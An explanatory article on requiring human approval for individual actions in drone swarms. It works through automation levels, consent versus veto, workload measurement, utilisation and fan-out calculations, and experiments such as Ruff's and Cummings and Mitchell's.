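# Human approval of individual actions in drone swarms and its effect on operator workload

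## What a swarm operator does and what it means to approve an action

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another and that a person directs as a group. Armed forces and rescue services want swarms because one person can, in principle, operate many vehicles at once. The number depends largely on how often the vehicles have to wait for that person. Under per-action approval, the system may not carry out a given action until a person agrees to it. Designers can apply this rule to one kind of action, such as firing a weapon, or to nearly everything the vehicles do beyond staying in the air.

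Suppose one operator is directing twenty drones as they search a valley. Smoke has closed the planned route, and the control software proposes a detour to the east. Two seconds later, it predicts that two drones will pass too close to each other and proposes that one climb. Then a sensor detects an unknown aircraft approaching fast, and the software proposes jamming its radio link. Under per-action approval, the operator now has three requests on the screen, and the software can't act on any of them until the operator answers. Leaving a request unanswered also has consequences, because the drones keep flying and the two on converging paths get closer.

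Pressing the approve button is a small part of the operator's job. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of swarms in crisis management, describes an operator who has little time to combine video, radar, laser scans and computer predictions into one picture. To judge the detour, the operator must know where the smoke is, what lies under the eastern route and whether the search will still finish. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide it into perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what is likely to follow. The software will accept an approval even from an operator who has done none of these.

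### Swarms and teams of drones

Internal coordination makes a group of drones a swarm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, defines a swarm as a group of systems that operate as a collective with a common goal, and whose operator steers all or part of the group instead of controlling each unit separately. On this view, many drones attacking at once without coordinating are at most a "proto-swarm". Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, also require at least three vehicles and a single command authority.

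In a team of individually controlled drones, each approval request concerns one vehicle, whereas in a swarm it can concern the position, task or shape of the group. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports on a virtual-reality game in which people used a helper robot to herd a swarm. Commands that acted on the outline of the whole group improved performance and lowered the workload that players reported. Much of the older research, however, used teams. Cummings and Mitchell's participants, for example, supervised four simulated aircraft that operated independently of one another. Such findings apply most safely to swarms in which each request still concerns a single vehicle.

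Swarms also differ in how they reach decisions. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, distinguishes four arrangements:

- Under central control, the vehicles send what they know to one planner, which gives each of them a task.
- Under hierarchical control, squad-level controllers direct the vehicles and take their own orders from controllers higher up.
- Under coordination by consensus, the vehicles exchange messages and settle on a solution by voting or by auction.
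- Under emergent coordination, each vehicle simply reacts to the others, as birds do in a flock, and the behaviour of the group results from that.

A person can read a central planner's proposal before anything happens, but a swarm with emergent coordination produces no proposal. A detour in such a swarm is only the sum of many small reactions, so there is no moment at which to approve it. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich conclude that decentralised control makes it virtually impossible to require human input, though people can still set limits beforehand or review the results. Their comparison of architectures uses qualitative ratings from the literature, not a test. Verbruggen notes that many swarm roboticists do not count centrally planned systems as swarms, and that decentralised ones appeal to militaries partly because they need less contact with the operator. Requiring approval brings back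 the need for contact, since a vehicle that has lost its link cannot receive an answer.

### Control loops and levels of automation

Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of a drone as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is guidance and motion, which keeps the aircraft flying. The next is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times, and avoiding threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost is managing the mission and the payload, meaning the sensors or weapons on board. A person or software must also monitor the system's health throughout. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, and a person who has to fly one aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier experiments on one person controlling several vehicles and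 found that every research team had automated the motion loop without explicitly discussing the choice.

Arguments about approval are therefore about the two outer loops. The detour belongs to navigation. Deconfliction, which means keeping vehicles from colliding or getting in each other's way in space, time or task, spans more than one loop. Planning routes that never cross is navigation, stopping two drones from photographing the same building is mission management, and a last-second swerve comes close to the motion loop. Defensive actions also span more than one loop. Flying around the unknown aircraft is navigation, but jamming it or shooting at it uses the payload. A rule that "defensive actions need approval" would cover both, although they differ a good deal in how fast they must happen and in what they can do to other people.

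Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) introduced the scale usually used to describe how much a machine does alone. It has ten levels, applied here to the detour.

| Level | What the computer does | The detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out a new route alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every possible route |
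| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one route, and the operator may enter it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drones turn east after a "yes" |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | The drones turn east unless a "no" arrives |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A message reports the turn |
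| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The operator can look the turn up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The drones turn east |

Per-action approval is level 5, which human-factors researchers call management by consent. A right of veto is level 6, or management by exception. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, however, merge levels 4 and 5 into a single category of consent, which leaves unclear whether the system or the operator carries out an approved action. An operator with three requests waiting might therefore only have to press a button for each, or might have to type in each route.

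A single system can use several levels of automation at once. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the aircraft flew themselves and had partial help with navigation. In the most automated version, the computer also armed and fired the weapons at level 6, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could veto this. The operator still had to re-plan routes when something unexpected happened, so releasing a weapon could require less of them than changing a route. Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning one level to a whole system, which makes it hard to tell which piece of automation reduced the operator's workload.

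### Approval, veto, notification and approval of a plan

The ten levels describe how much authority the machine has, but not how large a task that authority covers. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, treats task size as a separate dimension and illustrates it with an assistant who books travel. A traveller can ask to be in Los Angeles on Monday and approve one finished itinerary, or can insist on approving the flight, the car and the hotel one at a time. The traveller gives approval in both cases, but delegates a larger task when approving only the finished itinerary.

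Under plan-level approval, as with the single itinerary, the operator approves actions in advance. Before launch, the operator in the valley might accept a plan that lets the drones detour anywhere between the two ridges, climb or turn to stay fifty metres apart, and jam any unknown aircraft that comes within a kilometre. The drones could then take all three actions without requesting approval. Under a right of veto, the operator would see three countdowns, and each action would start when its countdown ended unless the operator vetoed it. With notification only, the operator would receive three messages about actions the drones had already taken. Miller calls this "inform", though he suggests that "report" might be a better word because the supervisor can no longer override the action.

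These arrangements differ in what happens when the operator is looking elsewhere. Under per-action approval, no proposed action goes ahead, while under a veto, all of them do. Under plan-level approval, the swarm does only what the plan allows, so its behavior depends heavily on how well someone set the plan's limits.

A single mission can combine these arrangements. Miller describes a mission to photograph a target in which the automation needs approval to launch an aircraft, has full authority over the flight to the target, and may only recommend how to take the picture. The operator in the valley could likewise approve the jamming, have a veto over the detour and only be told about the climb. Scharre suggests dividing the work when it is too much for one person, so that one person monitors the vehicles' health, another sets goals and another approves high-risk actions such as the use of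 force.

Policy documents tend to reduce all this to two phrases, a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define these more precisely. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes the person from in the loop to on the loop, which is a difference in kind, although the numbered scale presents it as one more step.

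Even with this repair, "in the loop" and "on the loop" are too coarse to describe how a swarm is controlled. "On the loop" can mean a ten-second veto over the jamming (which Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight), a review of the logs the next morning (asynchronous), or limits that someone set before launch (anticipatory). Only the veto can stop that particular act of jamming once the software has proposed it. Plan-level approval fits both phrases. The mission cannot start without the operator's signature, but the operator's influence over each detour flown under the plan is anticipatory. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses routes unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency according to settings the driver can adjust. That driver is both in the loop and on the loop during the same trip. A description of a swarm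 as having a human in the loop is therefore of little use unless it specifies which decisions that applies to.

The position of the approval gate also does not show how well the operator judges the action. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop however routine it has become, and they hold that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. Such a sign-off may also fall short of meaningful human control, a contested standard of real and informed influence.

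### Measuring the operator's workload

Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. That is one definition among many: Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68. Estimates of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle acceptably, depend on measuring it somehow, as do comparisons between approval rules. (Utilisation, the fraction of an operator's time that requests take up, is easier to count but leaves out how hard each request is.)

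The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, performance and frustration. An operator who had three requests in five seconds and then a quiet twenty minutes has to describe both periods with one set of answers. Researchers often combine the answers into a single score. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats a warning that this score may hide the causes of the workload. This matters for approval rules because requests that come too fast need a different remedy from requests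 that are too trivial to bother with. Some of the six ratings may also not suit the setting. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) examined whether fewer ratings would be enough for fighter pilots training in simulators.

Babaei and colleagues gave people a typical computer task and compared the index with a second workload questionnaire. They found little evidence that the two measured the same thing or detected the differences that researchers care about.

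Asking operators about their workload more often helps, up to a point. In field exercises for OFFSET, a swarm programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the last exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors. ZME Science lists heart-rate variability, posture and speech rate among the signals. An algorithm used the signals to continuously estimate overload and underload, which is also a problem because bored operators lose attention. Progressive Charlestown's *And how is this a good thing?* (2024) reports that the estimate crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time. A rating every ten minutes could miss these peaks, when hurried approvals are most likely.

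Physiological measures can be recorded continuously, but they are hard to interpret because bodies differ. Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration*, reviewed 25 studies of people working with industrial robots. Of these, 13 measured brain activity, 10 used heart measures and 7 measured skin conductance, with no consistent pattern in how researchers combined them. The review did not cover drones. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes 18 volunteers who directed a swarm through a language model. Their physiological signals showed less strain when the swarm completed a sequence of subtasks without help, and more when a sequence failed and the volunteer had to step in again. This fits the idea that interruptions tire people, but the failure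 and the extra work happened together, so the signals can't be used to determine which caused the strain.

A third method gives the operator a secondary task and treats slow or wrong answers as a sign that little capacity is left. Cummings and Mitchell used a chat window, through which simulated commanders sent questions during the mission. This is realistic because military operators do answer chat messages while they work. However, an operator might answer typed questions promptly while having no spatial attention left for judging whether two flight paths cross. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, people draw on partly separate mental resources for verbal and spatial work, and for hearing and seeing.

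The chat questions also tested situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell also counted the weapons that participants released on the wrong targets, because questions may not always be a valid measure of awareness. That count is closer to what matters in the field, but it reveals a lapse in awareness only when a wrong target happens to come up.

Operators' workload ratings and their accuracy do not always change together. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, then asked for the drone's colour and a workload rating. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to rate the work as hard as, or harder than, when its size had stayed the same, although their accuracy hardly changed. When the swarm had grown or shrunk by eight, accuracy fell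 after increases and rose after decreases, but the differences in rated workload largely disappeared. The participants only watched and approved nothing, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about approval. The results do suggest that an operator's rating partly reflects what came just before, and that a study of approval rules that reports only ratings or only errors could rank the rules wrongly.

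## How approval requests add up to more than one person can handle

One approval may take only a few seconds. With many vehicles the seconds add up, and the sum is simple enough to do on paper. If requests arrive at a steady rate, the fraction of the operator's time that they take up is:

utilisation = requests per minute × average decision time in minutes

Ten requests a minute at six seconds each keep an operator busy for the whole minute, a utilisation of 1.0. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, count perceiving and thinking as busy time, as well as pressing buttons. A person's actual utilisation can't go above 1.0, so a calculated figure of 2.0 means the approval rule creates twice as much work as one person can do.

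### Fifty drones and one operator

In this example, which uses invented numbers, fifty drones are searching a valley. Each drone requests a route change every five minutes, a deconfliction decision every two minutes and a defensive decision every ten minutes. The operator needs six seconds to answer each request.

| Actions that need approval | Requests per minute | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Route changes, deconfliction and defence | 40 | 4.0 |
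| Route changes and defence | 15 | 1.5 |
| Defence only | 5 | 0.5 |

The widest rule produces forty requests a minute, and the operator answers ten. Dropping deconfliction from the list removes more than half of the work but still leaves too much for one person, who can keep up only under the narrowest rule.

The six-second estimate probably understates the workload under the widest rule. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment took 81.5 seconds on average from selecting an aircraft with a problem to sending it a solution. They often had to work out the solution themselves, which takes longer than judging a finished proposal. But if the operator in the valley needed that long for each route change, the route changes alone would raise utilisation to nearly 14.

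### Fan-out

Fan-out comes at the same problem from the vehicle's side. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the time a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which they call neglect tolerance. They then work out what fraction of a person's time one robot demands, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

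fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) ÷ interaction effort

This equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one, which is how Cummings and Mitchell write it. Replacing "effort" with "time" hides the fact that most of the interaction happens in the user's head, where nobody can measure how long it takes. Olsen and Goodrich therefore chose a measure without units, which they meant for comparing interfaces.

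In the example, each drone sends a request every 75 seconds on average. The operator takes six seconds to answer, which leaves a neglect time of 69 seconds, so one operator can handle 69 ÷ 6 + 1 = 12.5 drones. Fifty drones is four times that number, which matches the utilisation of 4.0.

Neglect time is meant to measure how capable a robot is, but per-action approval shortens it regardless of capability. A drone that could search for an hour unaided has a neglect time of only 69 seconds if it must then stop and wait for approval. Flying more slowly would lengthen the time between requests. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance, though the mission also takes longer.

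The number of drones one operator can handle also depends on what each drone does while it waits. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replace neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and divide that by interaction time. Some robots keep working during the interaction, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers, and others stand idle, as a factory robot does while someone sets it up. The fan-out is 12.5 if the drones in the valley fly on usefully while the operator considers their requests, and 11.5 if they hover.

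Olsen and Wood estimate fan-out by giving a person more robots than anyone could use and counting how many are active on average. We can do the same count for the fifty drones under the widest rule. Suppose each drone hovers until its request is answered and sends no others in the meantime. The operator gets to each drone once every five minutes, and the drone then works for 69 seconds. At any moment, eleven or twelve drones are searching and nearly all the others are waiting.

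Olsen and Wood expect performance to level off as robots are added, and sometimes to fall if the surplus robots still need attention. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, based their model of the operator on the same pattern of shrinking gains followed by losses. According to Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, performance per robot falls smoothly as the team grows, because busy operators give each robot less time and leave it alone for longer. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size because fan-out depends so much on the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm.

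### Adding the waiting time

The original formula assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time is the time a vehicle spends queueing behind others or waiting for the operator to notice that it needs something. The time the operator spends thinking is already counted as interaction time. If each request in the valley waited six seconds before the operator turned to it, fan-out would drop from 12.5 to 6.75.

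Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in their four-aircraft simulation. Twelve people each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with thirteen. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits that occurred because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, and they made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help the computer gave. The cut was smallest for the version in which the computer fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is much less certain than the general finding that waits reduce capacity.

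Approval requests partly solve the bigger of these two problems, because the operator gets an alert for a request but not for a drone circling for no reason. However, a stream of prompts can also cause the operator to miss other things. One group in the experiment received computer recommendations for smoothing out busy periods and became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, then faced long queues late in the session.

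The revised formula is also limited, because waiting time rises with the number of vehicles and a figure measured with four aircraft doesn't apply to fifty. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and say it doesn't predict how many vehicles a person could actually control.

### Requests with deadlines

At a utilisation of 0.5, the operator who approves only defensive actions is busy half of the time, so an unknown aircraft may close on a drone while the operator is handling something else. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) observes that a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a person's. An answer that feels prompt to the operator can therefore reach the drone too late.

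Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Treat the operator as a server who handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average of five a minute. Decision times also vary at random around a mean of six seconds, following an exponential distribution, in which many decisions are quick and a few are very long. The chance that a request is still unanswered after *t* seconds is then

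e^(−(1 − *u*) × *t* ÷ *s*)

where *u* is the utilisation and *s* the mean decision time in seconds. For ten seconds this comes to e^(−0.83), or about 43%. The average request takes twelve seconds, half of it spent in the queue.

Some of these answers would be late even without a queue. An operator with no other requests would take longer than ten seconds 19% of the time, because the exponential distribution includes many slow decisions. Real decision times may well vary less. If every decision took exactly six seconds, about 30% of threats would still not be answered within ten seconds, even though the operator would be idle half of the time.

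The assumption that requests arrive independently is the most likely to fail in a swarm, and more answers are late when it does. Drones that fly together meet the same smoke and the same hostile aircraft, so their requests tend to arrive together. Suppose that every two minutes, ten drones detect a threat at once and each sends a request. The average is still five requests a minute and the utilisation is still 0.5. At six seconds per request, the operator answers the first in time, but the second drone waits twelve seconds and the tenth waits a minute, so nine of the ten answers are late. If all fifty drones sent requests together once every ten minutes, the average would be the same, but 49 of the 50 answers would be late.

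Bursts of requests may also cause the operator stress, in addition to delays. Some of Hunt and colleagues' participants said a sudden jump in the number of drones was stressful or made them panic, even though they only had to watch.

The order in which the operator takes requests can ease the problem. Under the widest rule, where the operator is never free, defensive requests would take about 18 seconds on average if they went to the front, instead of joining a queue that keeps growing. The operator would then have time for only five of the 35 other requests that arrive each minute.

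Sycara and Lewis report two experiments on the order in which operators respond to robots that need help. People ran simulated rescue robots that signalled when they were in trouble, and showing the signals helped. In the first experiment, operators did worse when the interface presented one robot at a time, in order of arrival, than when they could choose from a list. In the second, the robots had faults that took different lengths of time to fix, and the interface directed operators to the quickest repair first. Operators did about as well as with the open list on most measures, and they missed fewer victims. Taking the shortest job first gets the most jobs done, but it is a doubtful rule for approvals because the request that needs the most thought, such as whether to fire, would tend to wait the longest.

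### Approvals that grow with the swarm

So far each drone has sent requests at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the swarm. That holds for some kinds of approval only. Michael Lewis, who studies the control of robot teams, and his colleagues sort commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, borrowing the notation that computer scientists use for algorithms. Sycara and Lewis describe three classes:

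- Effort stays constant, written O(1), when one command covers any number of robots, as when an operator draws a search area on a map.
- Effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, O(n), when each robot works independently and needs the same attention as the others.
- Effort grows faster than the number of robots, O(>n), when the operator has to coordinate them. If two robots are pushing a box and one corner gets ahead, the operator must correct the other robot, and then the first needs attention again.

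Kolling's (2017) slides on human-swarm interaction include a drawing by Lewis that plots the three curves against a horizontal line marking the operator's cognitive limit. The steepest curve reaches the line with the fewest robots, and the flat one never reaches it. The curves show a hypothesized general shape and are not based on measured values, though Sycara and Lewis cite earlier experiments suggesting that control that requires coordinating the robots is extremely hard even with few of them.

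Sycara and Lewis put approving targets in the proportional class. The same reasoning sorts the other approvals in the valley:

| What the operator approves | How effort grows | If the swarm doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One plan or search area for the whole swarm | Constant | Still one decision |
| A detour for a single drone | With the number of drones | Twice as many decisions |
| A target | With the number of targets | Twice as many only if the drones find twice as many targets |
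| Evasion or jamming by one threatened drone | With the number of drones | Twice as many decisions |
| A manoeuvre to keep two drones apart | Faster, if the airspace stays the same size | Up to four times as many |
| A joint defence by several drones | Faster, if the operator must fit their actions together | Depends on how the actions interact |

Deconfliction requests grow quickly because each one involves a pair of drones. Fifty drones make 1,225 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If conflicts increase in proportion to pairs, doubling the swarm in the same valley raises deconfliction requests from 25 a minute to about 100, and total utilisation from 4.0 to about 13. If the search area also doubles, the drones are no more crowded than before, and utilisation rises only to 8.0.

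Counting pairs leaves out knock-on effects. If the operator approves a climb to avoid one neighbour, the drone may move into the path of another, which creates a new request. Cummings and Mitchell saw a similar effect with schedules, where accepting the computer's fix for one busy period sometimes created another.

How fast the operator's effort grows with the size of the swarm also depends on how designers package requests. Fifty drones facing the same jammer could send fifty requests, or the swarm could send one. Grouping requests into plans is the main way to bring the operator's effort closer to constant, but the operator then approves a plan rather than each action.

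### The 70% threshold

The usual limit on how much of an operator's time designers can safely fill is about 70%. Cummings and Mitchell state that people who work beyond this level perform significantly worse. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, summarises the research behind the figure. Schmidt (1978) found in air traffic simulations that delays rose rapidly as utilisation increased from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that performance fell significantly beyond 70% when people redirected cruise missiles, and Cummings and colleagues (2010) found the same effect when people used planning software to control several drones.

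Three studies over three decades, with different tasks, make a respectable case, but they don't all show the same thing. Schmidt measured delay, which climbs steeply in any queue as the server gets busier, even if the server is a machine that never tires. In the simple queue above, a request takes 12 seconds on average at a utilisation of 0.5, 20 seconds at 0.7 and 60 seconds at 0.9. Delay rises smoothly through 70%, so the right limit depends on how much delay the task can tolerate. The missile and drone studies are better evidence that people themselves get worse, but Cummings is an author of both, so they are not fully independent.

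Lee and colleagues' own experiment is evidence against a sharp limit. Twenty-eight people set the speeds of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds between stretches of continuous work. Utilisation, counted from the start of each break, ranged from about 33% to 90%. Errors rose roughly linearly, from about 28% of decisions at the lowest utilisation to 36% at the highest. The effect didn't build up from one stretch to the next.

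Limitations in the study weaken this evidence against a threshold. Every stretch of work ended at 90% utilisation, so nobody had a light session overall, and high utilisation mostly coincided with a longer time since the last rest. Lee and colleagues also fitted a straight line without testing whether a bent line would fit better. The participants were students with no experience of air traffic control, and they made many errors even when they were least busy.

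Seventy per cent is therefore a sensible but approximate planning limit. Under the widest rule, it would limit the operator in the valley to eight drones, down from the 12.5 that the basic formula allows. It is too lenient for approvals with short deadlines, since at that level about 61% of answers in the simple queue take more than ten seconds. The workload under the widest rule is so far above any plausible threshold that the exact threshold makes no difference.

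### Switching between vehicles

The six seconds in the example also have to include switching from one drone to the next. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, catching up on that robot's situation, solving its problem, and entering the command. When software proposes an action and the operator only approves it, the last two parts take less time. The first two remain, and Olsen and Wood expect them to grow with the number of robots.

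Software can choose which request the operator sees first by showing the most urgent one. The operator must still find out where that drone is and what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may take longer when the operator doesn't know why the software picked that drone. They suspect that regaining context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become. To allow for interactions that take longer as the number of vehicles grows, Hussein and colleagues multiply interaction time by a function of that number, which in the simplest case is the number itself.

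Interruptions make the workload harder to handle. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews research on this problem. People who kept switching tasks responded significantly more slowly and made more errors, and after an interruption they took a long time to recover their awareness of the main task. Similar tasks interfere with each other more, so fifty near-identical requests about near-identical drones seem likely to interfere a lot, although the studies in the review did not test that.

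Nobody has a good figure for how long the mental switch between aircraft takes. Cummings and Mitchell tracked the cursor, which showed when a participant was dealing with a particular aircraft but not when they had understood its situation. Scholtz's study of self-driving vehicles, *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, treated the time to regain awareness separately from the time to intervene, so it is at least not hidden in a combined average.

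A small delay at each switch can make requests take much longer to answer. If regaining context added four seconds to each defensive decision in the valley, utilisation would rise from 0.5 to 0.83, and the average time to an answer would rise from 12 seconds to 60.

### Adding operators

If one person can't answer all the requests, a commander could assign more people. Six operators could share the load of 4.0 and each stay just under 70%. That would still be far fewer people than older practice required. In 2007, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. An armed force that cares about approval could reasonably decide that using six operators for fifty drones is acceptable.

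According to Sycara and Lewis, more operators can control more vehicles if the vehicles work independently. Adding operators also helps with deadlines, up to a point. A second person sharing the queue of defensive requests would cut the share of answers that take over ten seconds from 43% to about 21%. A third could hardly reduce it further, because 19% of the decisions take longer than ten seconds even with no wait in the queue.

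Sharing one queue also has a drawback, because either operator may get a request from any drone, so both must follow the whole swarm. If they split the drones between them, each has half as many to follow, but one may be overloaded while the other is idle. About 29% of requests are then answered late.

Adding operators helps least where the drones depend on one another. Suppose eight operators each took six or seven of the fifty drones, regardless of where they flew. About 89% of the possible pairs of drones would then be split between two operators. To keep such a pair apart, both operators would have to agree on a manoeuvre, or one would have to act and tell the other. Giving each operator an area of the valley would make these shared conflicts rarer, but operators would have to hand over drones that crossed a boundary.

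Talk between operators also takes time. Suppose, again for illustration, that each operator spends two seconds a minute on each colleague. With six operators, utilisation is then 0.83 each instead of 0.67. It falls to 0.7 with ten operators, but beyond eleven it rises again because each new operator adds more talking time per person than they save in approval time. The turning point depends on the invented two seconds. *Automation Architecture* compared single-operator experiments, which can't supply a real figure, and recommends extending the research to teams.

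If the work were divided by type of decision, as Scharre suggests, each person would switch between fewer kinds of problem. In the valley, one operator could handle the defensive requests at a utilisation of 0.5. Route changes would have a total utilisation of 1.0 and need two operators. Deconfliction would total 2.5 and need four operators, each approving manoeuvres for drones that the other three were also moving.

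## Experiments comparing approval with a right of veto

Per-action approval requires the operator to answer every proposal, whereas an operator with a right of veto can save time by not responding to proposals they agree with. Whether a veto reduces workload depends on how often operators do this. Researchers began testing this in the early 2000s with small teams of simulated aircraft. Later papers cite these experiments both for and against approval, and at least one citation reports a result that the experiment did not produce.

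### Ruff's experiments with up to four aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, management by consent, which required the operator's approval, gave the best situation awareness and performance. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* also reports that, when the system was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of aircraft grew, but trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. These results favour requiring approval for the sake of performance as well as caution.

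Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues reported two follow-up experiments, each with 16 people, in a conference volume that Vincenzi (2004) edited, *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*. Neither experiment included manual control, but they compared consent with veto almost cleanly, because the software made the same kinds of proposal under both rules and only its action when the operator did not respond differed. It proposed new routes and drew red boxes around suspected targets in the aircraft's photographs. Under the consent rule it waited for an answer, while under the veto rule it went ahead after 40 seconds for a photograph or 15 seconds for a route.

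A 16-minute mission with four aircraft produced 66 photographs and 16 route proposals, or about five requests a minute. Participants also had to respond to 32 changes in a status light and to two unidentified aircraft.

In the first experiment, performance under the two rules differed little and in no consistent direction. People took about 12 seconds over a photograph under either rule, so the 40-second countdown rarely ran out, and nearly everyone with a right of veto was in effect still approving or rejecting each proposal. For this reason, Ruff and colleagues call their results on this point questionable. The number of aircraft and the software's reliability had larger effects. With four aircraft instead of two, people responded more slowly, left aircraft in threat zones for longer and rated the workload higher. When the software was right only 75% of the time, they made more errors and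 trusted it less.

The second experiment always used four aircraft and sometimes shortened the countdowns, to 15 seconds for photographs and 10 for routes. It also made the route decisions harder by requiring participants to do a simple calculation with two fuel readings before accepting. Consent and veto again produced no overall difference. But when the countdown was short, people with a veto rated the work as heavier and harder, and they hurried through the photographs. Under consent, where the system could not go ahead without approval when time ran out, the time limit did not affect participants' ratings.

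Ruff and colleagues expected the veto to reduce workload, but it seemed to increase it. Their explanation is that a mistake could now happen if the participant did nothing, so people hurried to answer before the software acted. The worry was reasonable, because with the short countdown 12.4% of the photographs, or about eight in a mission of 66, went through automatically. If the software was wrong about a quarter of those, two errors per mission would have gone through without anyone looking.

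Operators answered requests because they had time to, though perhaps barely enough. In the second experiment they spent an average of 11.7 seconds on each photograph, so 66 photographs took almost 13 of the 16 minutes. If they were working for all of that time, the photographs alone produced a utilisation of 0.8, but the average may include time when a photograph was on the screen while the operator dealt with a route. Approval and a right of veto differ much in practice only when requests come too fast to answer, as they do in the valley under the widest approval rule. Ruff and colleagues suspected that operators would also let the software act more often in longer missions, as their attention flagged.

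The follow-up therefore did not replicate the advantage of consent, and it hardly tested the alternative. Cummings and Mitchell correctly report that it found no difference. *Automation Architecture*, which they wrote with two colleagues, cites both the 2002 and 2004 papers as evidence that consent was superior, which is wrong about the 2004 paper.

### Cummings and Mitchell's strike simulation

Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators a harder job, in which four aircraft had to attack air defences on a tight schedule. According to Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, there were 19 targets in half an hour. Each target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon and a 20-second window for firing it. The aircraft took off with a complete plan that would have worked if nothing had changed, but during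 the session new threat areas and targets appeared, commanders added or dropped tasks, and an aircraft could develop a fault and have to return. The seven events in the easier session were spread out, but some of the 13 in the harder one came in clusters of two or three within a minute.

Nine of the 12 participants were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes. The best performer won $50. Each person used one of four versions of the software, and used the same one in both sessions.

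| Version | Level on the ten-step scale | Help with the schedule | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A text table of times and next actions | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | The same information on a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The operator |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

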